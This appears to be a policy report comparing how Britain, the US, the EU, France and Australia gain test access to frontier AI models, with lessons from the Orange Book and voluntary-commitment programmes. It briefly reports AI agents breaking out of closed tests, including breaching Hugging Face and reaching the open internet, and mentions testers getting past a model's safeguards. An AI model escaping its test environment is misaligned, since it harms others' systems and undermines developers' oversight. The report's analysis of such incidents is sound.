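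The reversal is only weak evidence against the bleakest reading. Britain got its access back because a minister persuaded the White House, and a later White House official could make the same request again. The agreements between the two governments offer no clear protection. When the British and American institutes became partners in April 2024, they agreed to share access to models, according to UK AISI. The technology agreement that the two governments signed in September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has a clause on the institutes that covers measurement, understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges but doesn't mention access.

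The US government's stated reason has some merit, because a government may want to patch its own networks before anyone else can use a dangerous model. But UK AISI's job is to find and report weaknesses, and its results also helped American users when CAISI had stopped publishing its own. Testing by both governments at once would have been faster than testing in turn, with a slightly greater risk of a leak.

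### A bill or a compact

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This approach works tolerably well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it does not give testers access to an unreleased model in California.

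On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee was mainly concerned about harms such as sexualised deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners, and it wanted whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the state disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access a model or halt its deployment.

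The committee also pointed out the main difficulty, which is that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the strongest models. A British law could still bind them as a condition of selling in Britain, but they might be less open with UK AISI if it could punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The government could protect that openness by keeping UK AISI as a research body and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, which would use them only when a company refused to cooperate.

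Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech his office published on 30 November, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that an international agreement on these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

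A G20 compact could reach companies that a British law might not, because the United States and China are both members. US membership also means the compact needs the consent of President Trump, who has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. A promise of independent checks would help UK AISI only if it specified who does the checks and when they get the model. The British government has planned a narrower change to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report more AI-related security breaches. That duty falls on the companies that are attacked and doesn't give anyone access to a model.

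### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union relies less on companies' consent because its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

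If the Commission has doubts about a model, it can go through several steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information (Article 91).
2. If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code (Article 92).
3. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
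4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with annual revenue below €500 million.

The EU AI Act also has a cooperative part, a code of practice that independent experts drew up and that was published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way, whereas a company that withdraws from a British memorandum has no such duty.

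These powers are strongest after a model goes on sale. The Act does not require a government test before launch, so the Commission may get access to a model later than UK AISI does. The law also did not give Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, quick access to Mythos. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have. The enforcement powers belong to the Commission, not to ENISA, and had been in force for only a few weeks when testing began.

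The law's first real test may come from accidents during development. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed, The Next Web reported. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a later Next Web article, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission had not yet announced any.

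Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they meant to run closed tests, but the Commission can answer that an agent breaking into another firm's computers is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. If the companies' interpretation prevails, European law will barely apply during the months when a developer uses a powerful model only internally.

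### Buying and building at home

France has its own developer, Mistral AI, based in Paris. The Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded Mistral a framework agreement in December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. The agreement makes Mistral's models, software and services available to all the armed forces and to public bodies under the ministry, such as the aerospace research centre ONERA. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure.

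Because the ministry runs Mistral's models on infrastructure in France, neither the US government nor an American company can easily switch them off. The Pentagon wanted the same protection from its own suppliers after the dispute with Anthropic. However, Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, and the company trains them on American chips. The ministry also can't easily threaten to leave Mistral if it wants a domestic supplier to survive. And France still needs somebody to test the American models, because the French navy can't learn what Mythos could do to its networks by using even a good French model.

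Britain is trying to grow suppliers through its Sovereign AI Unit. The unit says it has up to £500 million and can take equity in start-ups. Its remit runs from data and computing to frontier models (OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026)). Its first equity investment was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. The UK government gave six other companies time on public supercomputers, in several cases with a right of first refusal on future investments.

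The Sovereign AI Unit says a start-up can get up to 1 million hours of graphics-processor time. That is generous for a small firm, but a data centre with 100,000 processors would use that much in ten hours. Support on that scale won't give Britain its own equivalent of Mythos. The unit might produce a company whose product American developers need, which would give British ministers more to bargain with.

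### Sharing another country's tests

A country with neither a large testing body nor a frontier developer can use test results produced by others. Australia was still setting up its own AI Safety Institute when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026 and another with Britain in May. The British agreement covers sharing information on new capabilities and how to test for them (Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)). Germany and Britain issued a joint statement in June on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

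Relying on another country's test results costs little, and UK AISI also gives away much of its testing software. But the country relying on those results learns only what the tester is allowed to share. When Britain lost early access in September, any partner that relied on British results lost it too, even though that partner had no part in the dispute.

### The routes compared

| State | Legal basis | Access before release | What the state offers | What it can do if refused |
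|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Non-binding agreements | Often, but interrupted in September 2026 | Skilled testing, public-service projects | Lobby, publicise the refusal, test after release |
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary code | No routine test; ENISA had to negotiate | A large market and a recognised way to comply | Demand access, restrict sales, fine |
| France (armed forces) | Purchasing agreement with Mistral | Not the agreement's purpose | Military users and revenue | Keep using installed models if the licence allows, or buy elsewhere |
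| Australia | Non-binding memoranda | No public evidence of any | Research cooperation | Use partners' results, test after release |

A government's legal power over a developer gives it only as much leverage as its market is worth to that developer. Suppose an American developer earns $1 billion a year in Britain and $6 billion in the European Union, and early testing would cost it $50 million in delay. If either government could bar its model from sale for a year, the developer would agree to the tests. But suppose Washington objects, and the developer sees a 20% chance that sharing the model would lead to an American order costing it $10 billion. The expected cost of sharing rises to $2.05 billion, so the developer would give up its British sales but still share the model with the European Union.

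The figures are invented, but they suggest that a British access law would work better on a reluctant company than on one the White House had ordered to refuse. Britain could improve its chances by asking for the same access on the same terms as the European Union, because a developer that refused would then risk losing both markets.

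## Judging whether an arrangement works

Governments made voluntary agreements with companies long before frontier AI, and researchers have had decades to study how some of them turned out. The closest precedent is the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, through which the US government tested the security of commercial computer systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Manufacturers chose whether to take part, paid no fee for the tests, and hoped that passing would help them sell more to the government. The National Security Agency ran the programme and now has a similar job judging the cyber abilities of frontier models.

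### Free tests for commercial computers

The programme graded products against a 1983 rulebook known as the Orange Book. C2 was a basic grade for systems that let users control who could open their files and kept a log for auditors. From B1 upwards, the system itself had to keep classified information from people without clearance, even if a file's owner wanted to share it. The top grade, A1, required formal proofs about the design.

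Officials expected manufacturers to earn a C2 grade and then work their way up, but few reached the higher grades. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat tests of new versions, and only 15 were at the three highest grades. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later worked at Microsoft, mainly blames weak demand for the most secure systems.

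The tests were also slow. In *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, the National Computer Security Center told manufacturers in the mid-1990s to expect a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year. The evaluation would start after a preliminary review, ideally eight months before the product's release, so even on schedule the grade would arrive about four months after release. A similar delay would make a test of a frontier model nearly useless, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November.

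Disagreements over the rules made matters worse. An early draft of the Orange Book named real products as examples of each grade, but the final version left them out, so evaluators had only the text to interpret. The draft had listed IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as a likely C2. In 1984 it got a C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. That requirement was in the published rules, but other demands were harder to foresee. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted extensive design documents even for C2, where the Orange Book required little, and manufacturers hired people to write them just for the evaluators.

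One member of staff said, "We don't speed things up." The programme also lacked experienced staff. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* (National Academies, 1991) found that many evaluators had little or no background in building or analysing complex systems.

### Why agencies bought untested products

Government agencies that were supposed to buy products graded for security often bought whatever was available, had the features they wanted, or worked with the computers they already owned. The National Academies looked at 30 government requests for bids from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and only 13 cited official security standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 security requirement for personal computers because no product met it.

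The Air Force also adopted a secure database from Sybase while the government was still writing the rules for grading databases. The National Academies expected the Air Force to use the product for a full year before seeing any official result. This may have been a reasonable decision if the alternative was an older, less secure database. But each such purchase showed manufacturers that they could sell to the government without a grade.

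Getting a grade was expensive, even though the test was free. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, Smith cites one manufacturer's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation cost it $2.5 million in the mid-1990s. A company had little reason to spend that much if agencies would buy its product without a grade.

In 1987 the government told agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. Lipner thinks the policy worked, because many more products completed evaluations. But 28 of the 76 evaluations came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline. Most major manufacturers eventually got a C2 rating for their standard operating systems. Agencies then complied almost automatically, since they could hardly buy a commercial system without one.

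Britain did enforce its rule, according to Smith, who worked for a security company. Manufacturers had to go through a British evaluation to sell security products to the government. The European criteria that Britain used also let commercial laboratories do the testing, which eased the shortage of government evaluators. But manufacturers looked for the cheapest laboratories and criteria, and a laboratory that competes for customers has a reason not to be too strict.

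More testing did not clearly make computers safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products, and products that had passed an evaluation fared no better under attack than products that had not. By then an international scheme was replacing the Orange Book. Congress's auditors found in 2006 that the scheme's US managers had no evidence that it improved security, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). Agencies still complained that the products they needed were missing from the approved list or appeared there only in older versions. In 2014 the managers concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth the cost.

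Lipner judges that the programme did more harm than good, partly because it led researchers and manufacturers to work on features that customers never used. He gives it some credit for the basic protections that C2 required, which are common today, but manufacturers might have added them anyway.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) suggested checking a product's design early and then learning from how it performed in use. Customers would get the product sooner, but the first ones would have less protection. This approach suits ordinary software, which a manufacturer can repair with an update, but it is riskier for a model that could help attackers the day it is released.

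### Programmes that companies choose to join

The US chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its roughly 180 member firms had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes told a firm to reduce its pollution but let it decide by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

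In the raw figures, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s at plants whose owners took part and by 2.6% a year at other plants. But firms chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A firm that already planned to clean up could join at little extra cost. A heavy polluter might also join, either to learn from others or to hide behind their reputation.

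In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias using data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join, including its Louisiana plant. If the programme worked, pollution from the Louisiana plant should then fall.

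One study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, found no reduction in pollution at participating plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than at comparable plants outside the programme, a difference about equal to the industry's normal improvement in a year. King and Lenox had earlier found that members improved more slowly than other firms, but the effect was not statistically significant once they allowed for firms choosing to join. Neither study shows that Responsible Care reduced pollution, and whether it did any harm remains open. The programme had no outside certification until 2002 and no penalties for poor performance, so the findings are weaker evidence about programmes that have both.

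The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, had clearer goals. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. But it measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the programme existed counted towards the target.

The results of a voluntary programme can be misleading. Suppose 40 companies already plan to halve their pollution and 60 plan to cut it by 10%. If only the 40 join, the members' percentage cut will be five times everyone else's, even though the programme has changed nothing.

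All five major American frontier AI developers have testing agreements with the government, so there is no similar group without agreements for a statistical comparison. Someone judging these agreements has to look at individual decisions instead, and ask whether a company did anything it would not have done without the agreement.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The voluntary commitments that companies gave the White House from July 2023 show how hard it is to judge whether an arrangement works. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

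The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with four.

| Commitment or indicator | Result | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft | 17% on average; 11 companies got nothing | Some signatories hardly develop models, and secrecy can be part of good security |
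| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies got nothing | Companies have every reason to advertise such rewards, so a zero probably means there were none |
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% on average | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Sharing information with government | Two of 16 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements |

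Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, so a zero means that they found too little public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. A high score does not show that signing changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and may have been the companies that cared most about safety or publicity.

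All 16 companies had joined a government-run consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that joining led any of them to give the government non-public information. The two companies with specific agreements did give testers access to their models. A promise to cooperate is easier to check when a separate document states who gets access to what.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report their progress after six months. They also suggest different commitments for different kinds of company, so that firms that don't train models no longer have to promise to protect them.

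### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government, did not sign.

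Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the two-page text. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
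2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

The part about hacking responds to recent incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

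The outside audit improves on the early version of Responsible Care, but the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Like the chemical industry's codes, the text describes how to manage a risk but lets each company decide how much of it to accept. If companies choose their own auditors, they may also shop around, as computer manufacturers did.

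Trump called the safety agreement between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg described the commitment as a start.

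A moral obligation can still have some effect, because staff, investors and journalists can hold a company to a promise that its leader signed in public, provided they know what is happening inside the company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. An internal team like the one the commitment describes would help in such a case only if it could stop the work or take its concerns to the board.

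It is unclear whether the companies have kept the commitment. By early December there was no clear public sign that any of them had completed an outside audit or created a board committee because of it, but two months is too soon to conclude that they won't. Under the six-month rule that Wang and colleagues propose, each company would publish a report by 29 March 2027. The report should name the auditor, describe what the auditor examined, and list the measures the company had before it signed.

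### Capture by industry and by government

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or come to see the companies' success as the agency's own.

One documented sign of possible company influence in the United States is that CAISI must both test American models and defend the companies that make them against foreign rules. Finding that a leading model is unsafe would serve the testing role but make its maker harder to defend. This doesn't show that anyone has softened a result, and the administration may have assigned both duties without pressure from companies.

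A company can also become too dependent on a government and start putting the government's wishes ahead of those of other customers or the public. The Orange Book partly had this effect. Manufacturers spent years on mandatory controls because they expected the government to want them, but commercial customers had no use for the controls and the government bought few of the most secure systems. Lipner writes that IBM built a B2 version of one operating system, then gave it to a consulting company rather than keep selling it.

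The clearest recent sign is that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 from most of its customers at the government's request, probably more because it feared an order than because it wanted to protect its contracts. The delay might also have been good for security. It would be more worrying if OpenAI agreed to every such request, whatever the reason.

The two kinds of capture can occur together. An agency might go easy on a company's safety problems while the company does whatever the agency's political leaders ask, and both would describe this as good cooperation. Anyone judging the arrangement should therefore look for decisions that one side disliked, such as a test result that embarrassed a favoured company, or a case where a company refused a request and lost only the contract in question.

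### Eight questions to ask

The first six questions below follow from the problems in current arrangements. The last two come from the Orange Book programme, which disappointed even though it published its rules and results.

1. **Are the criteria in writing, where any developer can read them?** They should say which models the arrangement covers and what result would count against a release.
2. **Does the government publish results for the leading models?** It can leave out details that would help an attacker, but it should give the main finding and the date of the test.
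3. **Has a test ever changed a release?** The change can be a delay, a repair or a tighter safeguard.
4. **Do rewards follow results?** A company that does well should gain something that a company with poor results doesn't get. A reward just for taking part is not enough.
5. **Can a company criticise the government without losing business?** A company that has done so should still have its other government work.
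6. **Can either side leave?** Leaving should cost no more than the benefits of the arrangement itself.
7. **Do results arrive before the decision they are meant to inform?** That decision may be a release or a purchase.
8. **Do models that pass cause fewer problems in use?** The government needs to collect this evidence after release.

Anyone assessing an arrangement should question the government and the companies separately, and accept a yes only if a document or a dated event supports it. If there is no evidence either way, the answer is "unknown". Repeating the assessment after each major release is better than repeating it once a year, because access can change within weeks, as Britain found in September.

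For the third question, a "no" means more after many tests than after a few. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw serious enough to change its release, and the tests always find it. The chance that four models in a row have no such flaw is 66%, so a "no" after four tests would mean very little. For 40 models, the chance is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If none had led to a change, either the tests were weak, companies were ignoring them, or serious flaws were much rarer than one in ten.

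| Question | Orange Book programme | United States, December 2026 | United Kingdom, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Yes | No | No |
| Published results | Yes | No | Yes |
| A test changed a release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards follow results | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Criticism without losing business | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Either side can leave | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results before the decision | No | Unknown | No |
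| Fewer problems in use | No | Unknown | Unknown |

### The American and British answers

The United States doesn't meet the requirement for public criteria because its framework for reviewing new models is secret. Britain's three memoranda are public, but a developer that read them all still couldn't tell which of its models Britain would test.

Britain publishes results for leading American models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, while the US centre no longer does. But outsiders don't know whether UK AISI publishes every important result or only those that developers are comfortable with.

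American testing led Anthropic to make repairs, and British testing of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to do the same. Neither government has publicly shown that a company cancelled a launch because of a voluntary test. That might mean the models were safe enough, or that companies are more willing to make repairs than to give up a release date.

It is unclear whether companies gain anything from good test results, because no known purchase in either country has depended on a test. Either government could settle the question by stating in each contract notice whether officials considered a test and how much weight they gave it. The Orange Book shows that officials would also have to turn down some products they wanted.

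The conclusion that companies cannot safely criticize the American government rests on one court's finding that it retaliated against Anthropic. That conclusion could change if Anthropic's civilian work continues while it keeps fighting the Pentagon in court. No developer is known to have had a similar public fight with the British government, so that government's good relations with companies are hard to interpret.

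Most American developers can probably still leave their testing agreements, but Anthropic can't safely abandon the promises that ended the export controls it faced. That one case is enough to conclude that companies can't safely leave the American arrangements, because the others know the same could happen to them. Companies can leave the British memoranda freely, but that freedom also meant Britain couldn't insist on testing Mythos 5.1 before its release.

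That release is also why Britain gets a "no" on timing, even though UK AISI later had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Four days may be enough to run a test prepared in advance, but they leave a company little time to fix any problems the test finds. The American order allows up to 30 days, which should be long enough for many tests. Because the reviews are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials finish before the developer has made its plans.

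Neither government has shown that tested models cause fewer problems once people use them. Comparing them directly with untested models would be difficult because the leading American developers all take part. But testers could repeat the same measurement on each new release. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. If equally skilled experts with the same tools needed 60 hours for a later model, its safeguards would probably be stronger. Researchers could then check records of actual misuse to see whether the difference mattered outside the laboratory.
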